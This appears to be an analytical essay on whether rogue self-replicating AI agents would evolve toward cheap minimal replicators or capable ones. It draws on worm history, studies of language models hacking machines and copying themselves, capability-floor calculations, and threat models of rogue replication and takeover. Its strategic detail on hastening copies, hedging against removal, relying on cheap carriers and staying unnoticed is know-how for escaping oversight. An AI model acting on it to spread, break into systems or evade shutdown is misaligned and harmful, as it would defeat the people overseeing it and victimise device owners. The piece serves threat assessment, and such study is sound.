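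Even if agents could exchange their points for copies, a worse outcome for the group would not mean that selection acted against the smarter individuals. Suppose simple agents each earn 10 units a day. A smarter agent arrives that earns 12 and, by crowding the resource, reduces the others' income to 9. It can make more copies than its neighbors, so its type spreads. Once all agents are smart, they might each earn only 6, less than the simple agents earned at the start, but selection still favors the smart type if a simple agent among them would earn 5.

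The harm to the group would matter if separate groups competed, for example on isolated networks where overcrowded populations died out and others replaced them. Droplets had a similar effect in the RNA experiments by limiting how far parasites could spread. A poorer environment could also favor the type with the lowest R*, which might be the simple one. Johnson's experiment can't show which would happen, because the agents didn't reproduce and the simple and sophisticated ones never competed in the same group.

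### The experiment still missing

None of these studies had small and large models compete to reproduce while each paid for its own computation and earned money only by succeeding. Such an experiment could combine parts of the existing ones. It could start with equal numbers of agents on models of several sizes, preferably from one family, with the same scaffold. As in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, bankrupt agents would disappear. But successful agents would have to save up for each copy, and offspring would inherit their parent's model and prompt, with occasional changes to both.

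The environment would offer a limited number of tasks, so that successful agents left less work for the rest. The tasks would also have to vary in difficulty. To see how much this variation could matter, suppose a small agent uses one cent of computation per task and a large one uses five cents. Both attempt the same number of tasks, and copying the large agent costs either the same as copying the small one or ten times as much.

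| Tasks | Small model succeeds | Large model succeeds | Faster grower if copying costs are equal | Faster grower if the large one costs ten times as much to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40% | 80% | large, if a success pays over 10 cents | small, whenever either makes a profit |
| Hard | 2% | 50% | large, whenever either makes a profit | large, whenever either makes a profit |

The large model costs ten times as much to copy. It succeeds twice as often on moderate tasks, which is too little to offset that cost, and 25 times as often on hard tasks, which is enough. With real success rates and prices, the large model would gain the advantage at a different level of difficulty, which the experiment is meant to find.

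Research on prompt optimization suggests how to set the prices. *MO-CAPO* (2026) charges separately for the tokens a model reads and writes, with weights based on actual model prices. The charge for reading matters for agents with long memories, which must pay to reread their notes. In *CRAFT*, Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found that searches with one fixed weighting of accuracy against prompt length often recovered only a narrow part of the possible trade-offs. A selection experiment should therefore test many ratios of pay to computing price, because small models could win at one ratio when a slightly different one would have favored large models.

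The agents should also be able to combine models. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026), a language model repeatedly redesigned agents that could call any of nine priced models. One of the best low-cost agents, at $0.002 per programming problem, made a single call to GPT-5.4 with a short instruction, although the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was available. A stronger model can cost less to use if it needs fewer words. The agent with the highest score on those problems, at $0.054 per problem, used models from three companies and called others when their answers disagreed.

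Borthwick's agents faced little pressure to economize, because spending carried no penalty up to a set limit. In the four runs Borthwick followed in detail, the agents' accuracy, spending and amount of code all rose at every checkpoint. The designer also knew the goal, and the agents did not reproduce, so these runs don't show what natural selection would do. The experiment still needed would charge agents for every token, because an uncontrolled agent has no free allowance unless it steals one.

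Experiments on language-model agents can include reproduction. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents gathered energy in a simulated world and decided when to reproduce. They mostly did so when they had little more than the minimum energy needed. The copies in such an experiment can be entries in a database, so no program has to spread to another computer.

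The experiment would also need two controls. The first is a neutral condition, like that of Pilgrim and colleagues, to measure whether the rewriting itself favors longer prompts or larger models. The second is a set of separate runs that start with only small models or only large ones and allow mutations to switch between them. If both ended with the same mixture, as Avida's populations did regardless of how capable their ancestors were, the environment would explain the result better than the starting point. Researchers could then increase the removal rate, or make it higher for the most common type, to see whether defenders would change which model wins.

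## Self-copying software on real networks, from worms to AI

Self-copying programs have spread across real computers for decades, without an experimenter allocating resources. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, and a botnet is a group of infected machines under one operator's control. Some of these programs were tiny and others elaborate, so comparing them is the closest thing to a field trial of simple and complex replicators. But people wrote all of them, and each copied itself practically without error, so although we can see which designs multiplied, we can't tell which ones natural selection would have produced.

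### Fast worms and lasting ones

The Slammer worm, which broke out in January 2003, was 376 bytes long, about as much text as a 60-word paragraph. It fitted into a single packet of network data and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. An infected server sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. At first the number of infected servers doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and Slammer reached most of its 75,000 victims within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

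Being small helped Slammer, but a worm also has to search well. The first version of Code Red, a worm from July 2001, picked its targets with a random number generator that started from the same value on every machine, so all its copies worked through the same list of addresses. The second version used the same flaw and was nearly identical, including in size, but it started from a different value each time and spread far faster. On July 19 it infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

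| Program | Year | Approximate size | Reach | Speed | Infected machine after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 2001 | 4 kilobytes | 359,000 | under 14 hours | clean until reinfected |
| Slammer | 2003 | 376 bytes | 75,000 | mostly within ten minutes | clean until reinfected |
| Witty | 2004 | under 1 kilobyte | 12,000 | half an hour | often damaged |
| Conficker | 2008 | around 100 kilobytes | millions | about two months | still infected |
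| Mirai | 2016 | around 100 kilobytes | 600,000 at its peak | 65,000 in the first 20 hours | clean until reinfected |

The small worms clearly spread faster, but it is harder to say whether the elaborate ones lasted longer. Witty, another tiny worm, overwrote parts of its victims' disks and so destroyed the machines it ran on. Conficker, by contrast, was designed to persist. It could spread through a Windows flaw, weak passwords and USB sticks, and it blocked security updates. Every day it calculated a new list of internet addresses where its makers might have left instructions. About a million machines were still infected six years after it appeared.

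Conficker's makers had gone quiet long before then, so the features that let them send instructions can't explain its survival. In March 2009 they had released an upgrade with better communications and stronger defenses against security software, but no code for spreading. The upgrade was the smarter program by most standards, but because it couldn't spread, its numbers dwindled as people cleaned or replaced their computers. The older versions kept infecting new computers.

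Mirai instead lasted by reinfecting the same devices. It broke into cameras, routers and similar devices by trying about 60 factory-set passwords. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which was stored only in memory, but few owners changed the password, so the device was soon infected again. After Mirai's creators published the code in 2016, other people modified it, and their versions remained active for years. Even Slammer, the simplest of these programs, was still circulating more than a decade after its ten-minute outbreak.

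So persistence seems to have depended at least as much on the victims as on the software's design. Companies quickly repair important database servers, but a program on a forgotten camera gains little from elaborate defenses against removal because nobody tries to remove it.

Slammer also needed no intelligence because all its targets had the same flaw. WannaCry likewise relied on a single Windows flaw to hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. A fixed program is hard to beat when every target shares a flaw, until people install the patch. An agent that can work out a different attack for each target should have its biggest advantage where targets differ or keep changing.

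### Language models that break in and copy themselves

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, report what they believe is the first case of an AI model both breaking into a computer and making a complete copy of itself. Earlier tests had covered only parts of the process. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of tasks for the separate skills needed, such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on it. They judged that the five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat, although the models could do many of the parts. In another early experiment, Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had already given it access to the target machine. In a wider test, 11 of 32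 AI systems could copy themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters.

Air and colleagues instead made the agent find its own way into a website with one easily exploited security flaw and no other defenses. They prompted it to break in and install a full working copy of itself, meaning the model, the software to run it and the agent's scaffold. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

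| Model doing the work | Parameters | What it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | itself | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

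These figures leave out runs in which the model refused. The 122-billion-parameter model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate across all runs was only about 7%.

The smallest open-weight model did best, but this is weak evidence that selection would favor simpler replicators. The gap between 33% and 19% could be chance, and the smaller model was also from a newer generation and used a different scaffold. It is also more demanding in one respect, needing more computation per token because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each one, while the 122-billion model uses only about 10 billion. But the smaller model ran on one data-center chip instead of two, and a replicator that needs only one chip can run on more machines.

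Claude Opus 4.6 was much more reliable than any open-weight model, but it had no access to its own weights, so it installed a Qwen model instead. If that Qwen model then had to spread by itself, it would succeed about as often as other Qwen models, and the 81% success rate would have lasted only one generation. A capable agent that cannot copy its own weights can still have many descendants this way, but they do not inherit its ability.

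Air and colleagues tested whether copies could make further copies by starting Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States, and its copies went on to machines in Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In separate tests with the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third, where the targets had other kinds of flaws.

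Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the machine they were on, though nobody had suggested this. Downloading means the parent doesn't have to send the weights over its own internet connection. But the offspring gets the published weights, so it wouldn't inherit any improvement the parent had made to its own.

Experts dispute how far these results would carry over to real networks. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought even a medium level of monitoring would make the outcome look less frightening. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control.

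### A worm that shares its models

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm on a more varied network. Their isolated network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, in which they had planted common security weaknesses. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. Over 15 runs of seven days each, it gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

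That is growth from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling about every 1.6 days on average. Growth was presumably faster early on, before targets became scarce, but Slammer's first doublings were still thousands of times faster. But Slammer could not have infected most of this network, because it had only one method of infection.

The worm also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. It read the security advisories and worked out how to exploit the flaws they described. A fixed program can't do this unless somebody updates it, so an AI worm might keep spreading by using newly announced flaws against machines that haven't been patched yet.

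When the worm captured a machine with a suitable graphics chip, it installed a model there, and copies on weaker machines sent their questions to that model. The population therefore had a few copies that needed a lot of computing power and many that needed little but depended on those few. This resembles the mixtures of hosts and parasites in the RNA experiments, except that the dependent copies also helped by extending the worm's reach. People designed this division of labor, but it shows that such a mixture can work, and that "simple or smart" may be the wrong question for a population whose members share one model.

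Guan and colleagues think that small models have done badly at hacking mainly because they lack specialized knowledge, and less because they reason poorly. Their scaffold supplied relevant facts at each step and kept track of earlier discoveries. If they are right, a replicator can make up for a small model with better text files and tools, which take up far less space than a bigger model. But the researchers wrote this scaffold themselves, and it is much less clear that an uncontrolled agent would write one as good.

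Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so it would have been easier to catch than a criminal's version and may have spread more slowly.

### Small models on cheap devices

All of these replicators depended on powerful graphics chips, which are expensive and usually have attentive owners. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, considered replicators that would instead run on smart ovens, TV boxes and other household devices.

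They first showed that such devices can run a fairly capable model. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer would take almost 13 minutes. People had divided up the model and connected the boxes, so this tested the hardware, not the model's ability to spread.

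A second test examined whether a model could get a model running on an unfamiliar machine, which requires choosing software that suits the processor, matching versions and dealing with errors. Ordinary malware doesn't have to solve this problem because it brings everything it needs and its developers have prepared it for known types of device. In the test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article in the Chinese technology press, identifies the first model as Qwen3.5-9B and the one it installed as Llama 3.1-8B, so it was not copying itself.

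The 9-billion-parameter model improved when each new instance inherited the previous one's error logs, notes and record of what it had tried. The success rate was 45% in the first generation and between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights. This is the Lamarckian inheritance that Lo and Zhao modeled, on a real task. Every generation inherited the notes whether they were good or bad, so this isn't selection, but it shows that a lineage with a small model can become more capable without becoming noticeably larger.

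Access to a stronger model did not help. The researchers let the 9-billion-parameter model query Claude Opus 4.8 for advice, but according to 量子位, difficult failures confused it so much that it could not work out what to ask. This suggests that an agent that saves money by running on a small model and buying occasional help from a large one needs a small model good enough to detect when it is stuck and describe why. A text-file replicator avoids this problem by letting the large model make every decision, but it then has to pay for every decision.

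In the last test, which combined the steps, Zhou and Freeman simulated a network of eight Android devices on rented cloud computers and planted a worm on one device. The worm had to find the other devices, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

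But GLM-5.2 could not have moved to those machines itself. It has 753 billion parameters, and its weights take up 1.51 terabytes, according to Newkirk (2026) in *GLM-5.2*. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would fill the entire memory of about 94 of the TV boxes. The model it installed was again Llama 3.1-8B. A population that had to rely on that model would probably have stopped spreading after the first generation, since even newer models of similar size could not complete the sequence.

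爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), another Chinese article, reports that no model is yet both small enough to fit on the devices (about 30 billion parameters at most) and capable enough to complete the whole sequence. Small models have been improving by 13.7 points a year on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. If that continues, they will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026. The forecast assumes that models improve at replication as much as they do on general benchmarks. This is plausible, but a model's average score may not closely predict how well it avoids mistakes over a long sequence.

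### How much the tests made easy

Critics objected that the experiment was set up to succeed. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). Reuters also notes that the simplified tests left out some security steps (*AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

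Zhou and Freeman accept much of this. They treat the results as an upper limit because the machines had no login, and *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The missing login distorts the results less for this class of device, though, than it would for a company's server. Mirai needed only a short list of factory-set passwords to infect hundreds of thousands of devices, and Kimwolf, a more recent botnet, took over more than two million, mostly off-brand TV boxes.

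An AI replicator would also have to compete with those botnets for devices, a problem that the tests did not include. Ordinary malware has probably already found any device that is easy to break into. Mirai removed rival malware from the devices it infected and blocked some of the ways in. A 100-kilobyte program that can take over a TV box in seconds would usually get there before an AI agent that needs a day. The AI agents might be left with the devices that fixed programs can't take over, and they would then need their capability just to find somewhere to run.

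Saxton also tried a small model on cheap hardware, though not for replication. He ran Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, a 768-megabyte file, on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that already controlled some of the lights in the house. The model got three rules and a list of three permitted devices. It followed the rules but then switched on a light that was not on the list. A mistake like this is harmless with a light, but it could easily make a replicator fail during a long sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before.

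AI agents can already carry out large attacks outside the laboratory. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) describes an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 in which an autonomous system of agents took tens of thousands of actions. But an attacker can run any number of agents on their own hardware, so even a large attack is not evidence that the agents are spreading by themselves. To confirm self-replication, investigators would need to find copies that had started further copies without the operator's help.

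### How long a copy takes

A replicator's size limits how fast it can copy itself. The table assumes that the replicator can use all of a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second or a data-center connection of 1,000 megabits a second. For text files, the table uses 50 kilobytes, the size of a typical text-file agent.

| What has to move | Size | Home upload | Data-center connection |
|---|---|---|---|
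| Slammer | 376 bytes | 0.15 milliseconds | 0.003 milliseconds |
| Text files | 50 kilobytes | 20 milliseconds | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 1-billion-parameter model, 4 bits | 768 megabytes | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 9-billion-parameter model, 4 bits | 4.5 gigabytes | 30 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 9-billion-parameter model, 16 bits | 18 gigabytes | 2 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| GLM-5.2, 16 bits | 1.51 terabytes | 7 days | 3.4 hours |

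The compressed 9-billion-parameter model is about 12 million times the size of Slammer, so it could never spread from one home to another in minutes, however good it was at breaking in. Downloading the model from a public model library would usually be faster than copying it from another home, because most home connections receive data faster than they send it.

Even so, sending the file is probably the smaller part of the delay. According to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026), each copy would take a day or more. Slow hardware could account for most of that time. Suppose an agent has to write 20,000 tokens to find a device, get into it and set up a model. At 0.39 tokens a second, that takes about 14 hours, compared with half an hour to send the 9-billion-parameter model. Halving the number of tokens would save seven hours, while halving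 the file size would save 15 minutes.

Selection would act much more strongly on such a replicator's thinking time than on its length. This could favor a smaller model, which writes faster on the same device, or a better one, which makes fewer mistakes and so has less to write. It would also favor agents that keep good notes. An agent that already knows how to set up a certain brand of TV box can skip most of the work, and if it saves the procedure as a short script, the next copy hardly needs a language model for that step.

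Growth at this pace can still produce a large network. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If it were three days and nothing slowed the spread, one infected device would become two million in about nine weeks. Stanciuc reports that a network of that size would have roughly as much computing power as 40 H100s, a common type of data-center chip. Those chips could fit in five servers, so a single capable agent that took control of five such servers would match the computing power of all two million devices, although defenders could shut it down in an afternoon.

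### The moving capability floor

A replicator sustains its numbers if each copy makes at least one working copy, on average, before it disappears. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, and a copy can make a attempts in its lifetime, the condition is

q × a ≥ 1

so the capability floor is a success rate of 1/a. At the 9% and 6% that Air and colleagues measured for the later steps of their chain, a copy would need about 11 or 17 attempts. If each attempt took an hour, it would have to survive for most of a day. Against targets with no defenses, then, some open-weight models may already be above the floor. Real targets would lower q, and people who remove infections quickly would lower a.

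This also helps explain how models can do the separate steps but fail at the whole task. Air and colleagues divided replication into eight milestones. If a model passes each one with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all eight with probability p⁸. The last column of the table adds four more steps, which a better-defended target might require.

| Success rate per step | All 8 steps | All 12 steps |
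|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 7% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |

A modest improvement in reliability can therefore move a model from well below the floor to well above it. The two 35-billion-parameter models that Air and colleagues tested may be an example. The older one gained full control of the target in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor gained full control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%. The difference in control is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in working copies could be.

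Developers lower the floor, measured in model size or price, whenever they release a better small model. Other people lower it by writing software that needs less hardware. JustVugg's *colibri* is a program for running GLM-5.2 on a home computer with 25 gigabytes of memory. It reads parts of the model from disk as needed, so the weights don't all have to fit in memory. The model would run slowly, and TV boxes don't have enough memory or disk space for it, but many desktop computers do.

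A better small model allows replicators to exist that could not sustain themselves before, but they would then have to compete with larger ones and would not necessarily take over. With easy targets, the 95% model in the table succeeds about four times as often as the 80% one, so the weaker model keeps up if it can make about four attempts for each one by its rival. It probably could on cheap devices, where it has little to lose from a failure. With the four additional steps, it would have to make about eight. Making targets harder to break into thus raises the minimum capability a replicator needs to sustain itself and, among those that still can, favors the more capable ones.

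## What each answer means for threat models of rogue replication

A threat model describes how something could cause harm, including the steps it would have to take, their order, and what might stop it. Threat models of rogue replication usually assume that the agents that spread are capable. For instance, in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect copies that are better at earning money and avoiding shutdown to displace less capable ones. If minimal agents that cost little to run spread most instead, some of the predicted harms would become unlikely and others could start much sooner.

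### METR's rogue population

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It defines an AI as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" if the AI can make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another. The definition does not require the AI to escape its developer's control, since the weights might already have leaked. The four agents tested, which ran on GPT-4 and Claude, managed only the easiest of 12 tasks. One agent, told to steal a volunteer's university password with a fake email, researched a different person with the same name.

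A population of simple replicators can change strategy even if no single agent can. Suppose a thousand agents each use a different fixed method, and nine hundred of those methods stop working. The other hundred agents keep copying themselves, and the population soon returns to its original size, using only methods that work. It first loses 90% of its members, a loss that agents able to switch methods would avoid.

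In 2024 METR turned the list into a sequence of events in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. First a capable model gets loose, because its developer releases the weights, someone steals them, or the model copies itself out. The agents then earn or steal money and buy computing power for more agents, which earn more. They spread over hidden clusters of machines that the authorities can't easily shut down, and the population grows until it can do the work of thousands or even millions of people. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a supplier or a boss to trick staff into sending money, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could get chips through shell companies or buy gaming graphics cards.

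At the running costs in the earlier growth example, $300 million a year would support about 41,000 large agents at $20 a day each, or 820,000 small ones at $1 a day. But small agents probably couldn't earn that money. This kind of fraud can require keeping up a false identity through days of correspondence, and the agents would also have to launder the proceeds and hide their servers. A minimal replicator would more likely use other people's devices without paying and survive by reinfecting them, as Mirai did. METR's sequence therefore applies mainly if selection favors more capable agents.

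METR gave rogue replication lower priority than AI that speeds up AI research. That order makes sense if only highly capable agents can replicate, because such agents could probably also do much of an AI developer's research, with larger consequences. The order is harder to defend if minimal agents can spread, since they would arrive years earlier.

In its late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still treated rogue replication as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, but thought it very unlikely within six months. The model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Even an aggressive extrapolation put this time horizon at no more than 13.5 hours by April 2026, and METR considered anything below 20 hours insufficient for rogue replication. It also expected agents to do worse outside benchmarks, especially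 with police and fraud investigators working against them. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine.

That forecast covered only the months to April 2026. Air and colleagues cite METR's 2026 estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a time horizon of 2 hours and 40 minutes in late 2025 would reach about 21 hours a year later, just past the 20-hour mark. The time horizon alone would then no longer rule out that agents can hold out against investigators, though it wouldn't prove that they can.

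Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. Selection would have little to do with the start of such a deployment, because the agents would already have a frontier model and the chips to run it. They would become simpler and need less compute only after many rounds of copying elsewhere, if at all.

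### Selfish without being smart

The best-known evolutionary argument for worrying about capable AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In his account, companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI outcompete those that hold back, and the AIs best at gaining influence spread. Selection also tends to favor selfish traits, which help their carrier spread at others' expense. Kinship and the exchange of favors restrain selfishness among animals, but they would give AIs little reason to treat people well. Capable, selfish AIs would then leave people with little control over their own future.

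The part of the argument about selfishness doesn't require selection to favor capability. The 45-instruction parasite in Tierra was selfish, though it was only about half as long as the program it exploited. But the claim that AIs will grow more capable and the conclusion that people would lose control to them both require selection to favor capability. In Hendrycks's argument, it does so because customers and generals want capable AIs, which is a breeder scenario. That reason doesn't apply to agents that no one controls.

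An agent that is both intelligent and selfish would most likely come from developers who built the intelligence and then lost control of the agent, because human breeders reliably produce intelligence and an open environment reliably produces selfishness. The danger would be greatest after selection had made the agent's descendants selfish but before it had made them simpler and less capable to save compute. If selection in the wild favored capability instead, this period would not end.

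Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich object, in *The Selfish Machine*, that market competition isn't blind selection, because companies, customers and regulators choose obedient and helpful AIs, much as farmers chose docile animals. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. This assumes that the feral AIs would stay intelligent.

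### Domesticated or feral

The same disagreement returned in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems may soon evolve in the full Darwinian sense. They pointed to open-weight models and freely shared agent templates, which hobbyists, customers and criminals all copy and modify for their own purposes, a process they considered closer to ecology than to farming.

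In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his published commentary, Boudry replies that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs and medieval crops, and their varied aims made it less likely that every lineage would end up with the same traits. Even a criminal who develops an AI for attacks is selecting for traits that a person wants. Boudry also notes that decades of selection for stronger chess programs have not made them harder to control. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues regard as a step toward the ecosystem scenario, still keeps or discards agents according to benchmarks that people chose.

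Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders judge an AI by its behavior and can't test for every rare disaster. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will miss it. They cite Air and colleagues' break-in experiments as evidence that uncontrolled replication is becoming possible, and they appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty doesn't justify delaying precautions when the damage could be irreversible. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders never understood genetics either, and that excessive caution about nuclear power has itself led to deaths. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and expects that some will eventually get loose anyway, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how soon that will happen.

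Neither side asks whether feral AIs would become simpler. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the original paper mentions both Tierra's parasites, which skipped part of the work of copying, and the arms races in Avida that built up complexity. It doesn't settle whether AI agents would evolve more like the parasites or more like the organisms in Avida. Müller and colleagues suggest watching for the level of complexity "required to enable evolution toward further increases in complexity". But reaching that level only makes an increase possible, and a lineage can still lose complexity it has already evolved. Spiegelman's RNA came from a virus whose ancestors had evolved every gene it carried, and it lost most of them in the test tube.

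The harm Müller and colleagues fear may not require capability to increase. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their reasoning, AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator will sooner or later divert something that people need to survive. That conclusion doesn't follow for a minimal replicator. An agent that can only run on off-brand TV boxes will run out of them long before it threatens anyone's electricity supply. To keep growing, it would have to enter better-defended systems, which might take capability it doesn't have.

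Boudry's reassurances also depend on whether selection favors simple or capable agents, though he doesn't put it that way. He points out that malware and its opponents have fought for decades without a catastrophe, that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that viruses often become less deadly. These are all simple replicators, so they are good precedents for a world of minimal agents. In a footnote he mentions an exception, the large animals that humans drove to extinction toward the end of the last ice age. He says those animals were no match for a uniquely intelligent species, whereas feral AIs would face domesticated AIs. If selection favored capable agents, the case for optimism would rest almost entirely on defenders having better AI and using it in time.

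Another weakness of the comparison with viruses that grow milder is that an AI replicator's host is a computer, not the computer's owner. A virus that kills quickly loses chances to spread, so selection can favor milder strains. Among AI replicators, selection would favor agents that keep the computer running and don't slow it down noticeably, but emptying the owner's bank account would reduce an agent's spread only if the owner then wiped the machine.

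### Will text-file replicators be cheap and numerous?

Forum writers have debated the same question for text-file replicators. One prediction is that they will be strongly r-selected. As soon as an environment can support a few, they will fill it and every similar one nearby. Copying takes almost no resources, and an agent can deliberately adapt each copy to a slightly different niche. On this view, the first ones would be incompetent scammers that collect the easiest cryptocurrency and spend it on mostly useless computation.

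Agents are also bad at holding on to money, which is a reason to make many copies. Suppose a parent has $1,000, and any copy has a 20% chance of falling for a trick that empties its account. If the parent gives everything to one copy, there is a 20% chance that nothing survives. If it makes a hundred copies with $10 each, about 80 survive, unless the same trick works on all of them. But each copy also needs enough money to last until it first earns some. If that takes $50, all hundred copies run out, whereas most of twenty copies with $50 each would survive.

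Agents that copy themselves cheaply can still run on expensive models. In the growth formula's original example, the small variant grew faster because the large one cost ten times as much to copy. Text-file agents cost nearly the same to copy whichever model they call. If each copy needs a $10 server account, the small variant's profit of $2 a day pays for a fifth of a copy, and the large variant's $10 pays for a whole one. The large variant therefore grows five times as fast, before losses.

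The large model's advantage shrinks if new copies need time to start earning, because the parent has to pay for the model until they do. With a ten-day wait, a small copy needs $20 in total and a large one $210, and the small variant grows about twice as fast. The two grow equally fast at a wait of about 2.7 days, ignoring the growth that both lose by waiting. An agent that can begin a profitable fraud within hours would therefore do best with a large model, while one that first has to build a reputation on a freelance site might do better with a small one.

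Skeptics of rogue replication object to its running cost. An agent that works reliably for long periods needs one of the best models and a long memory, and there may not be enough easy money to pay for many such agents. This would limit their number but would not prevent a small population. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, which already pays real Bitcoin for each new copy of itself and runs the copy on a server from a commercial marketplace. An agent can therefore rent a server without fraud or a break-in, though finding customers or victims is harder.

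Another objection is that agents are passive. In early 2026, people who used OpenClaw reported that it kept asking for permission and rarely started anything on its own. That made a spontaneous outbreak unlikely, but even if the average agent is passive, selection needs only one lineage that keeps copying itself, and a person could start one on purpose with a few lines of text. Some agents have also been less passive, and those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait for permission.

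The most serious objection is that rogue agents depend on commercial models. A company that notices a rogue agent can close its account, and copies that all call the same company's model could all stop on the same day. But the agents are hard to notice because their requests are a tiny share of the trillions of tokens these companies process daily. Agents could also move to open-weight models as these improve. They would then need their own hardware or a less careful hosting company, and the cost difference between small and large models would matter again.

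Some forum writers expect most self-replicating agents to be welcome, since honest trade is a much larger part of the economy than crime. But honest self-replicating agents would have to compete with commercial agents that have legal contracts and customer support, while agents that steal computing power can undercut everyone.

### Pests, strongholds and carriers

Selection could produce a large population of minimal replicators, a smaller population of highly capable agents, or a mixture in which copies that need little compute get their answers from capable models running elsewhere.

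| | Many minimal replicators | Fewer, highly capable agents | Cheap carriers calling capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | small thefts, spam, overloaded networks | large thefts, blackmail, sabotage, development of stronger successors | fraud and break-ins at large scale, as skilled as the model allows |
| Speed | doubling in minutes to days | doubling in weeks or months | as fast as agents can open accounts or infect devices |
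| Warning signs | many infected devices and plenty of samples to study | unexplained computing bills, shell companies, a few unusual thefts | many new accounts with similar requests, or devices contacting the same server |

Minimal replicators would behave like pests, multiplying so fast that people would notice them early. A population that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month. A capable population that doubles every 30 days would need ten months for the same growth. It might go unnoticed for most of those months, because its members would be few and good at hiding, so its slower growth might not give people more time to respond.

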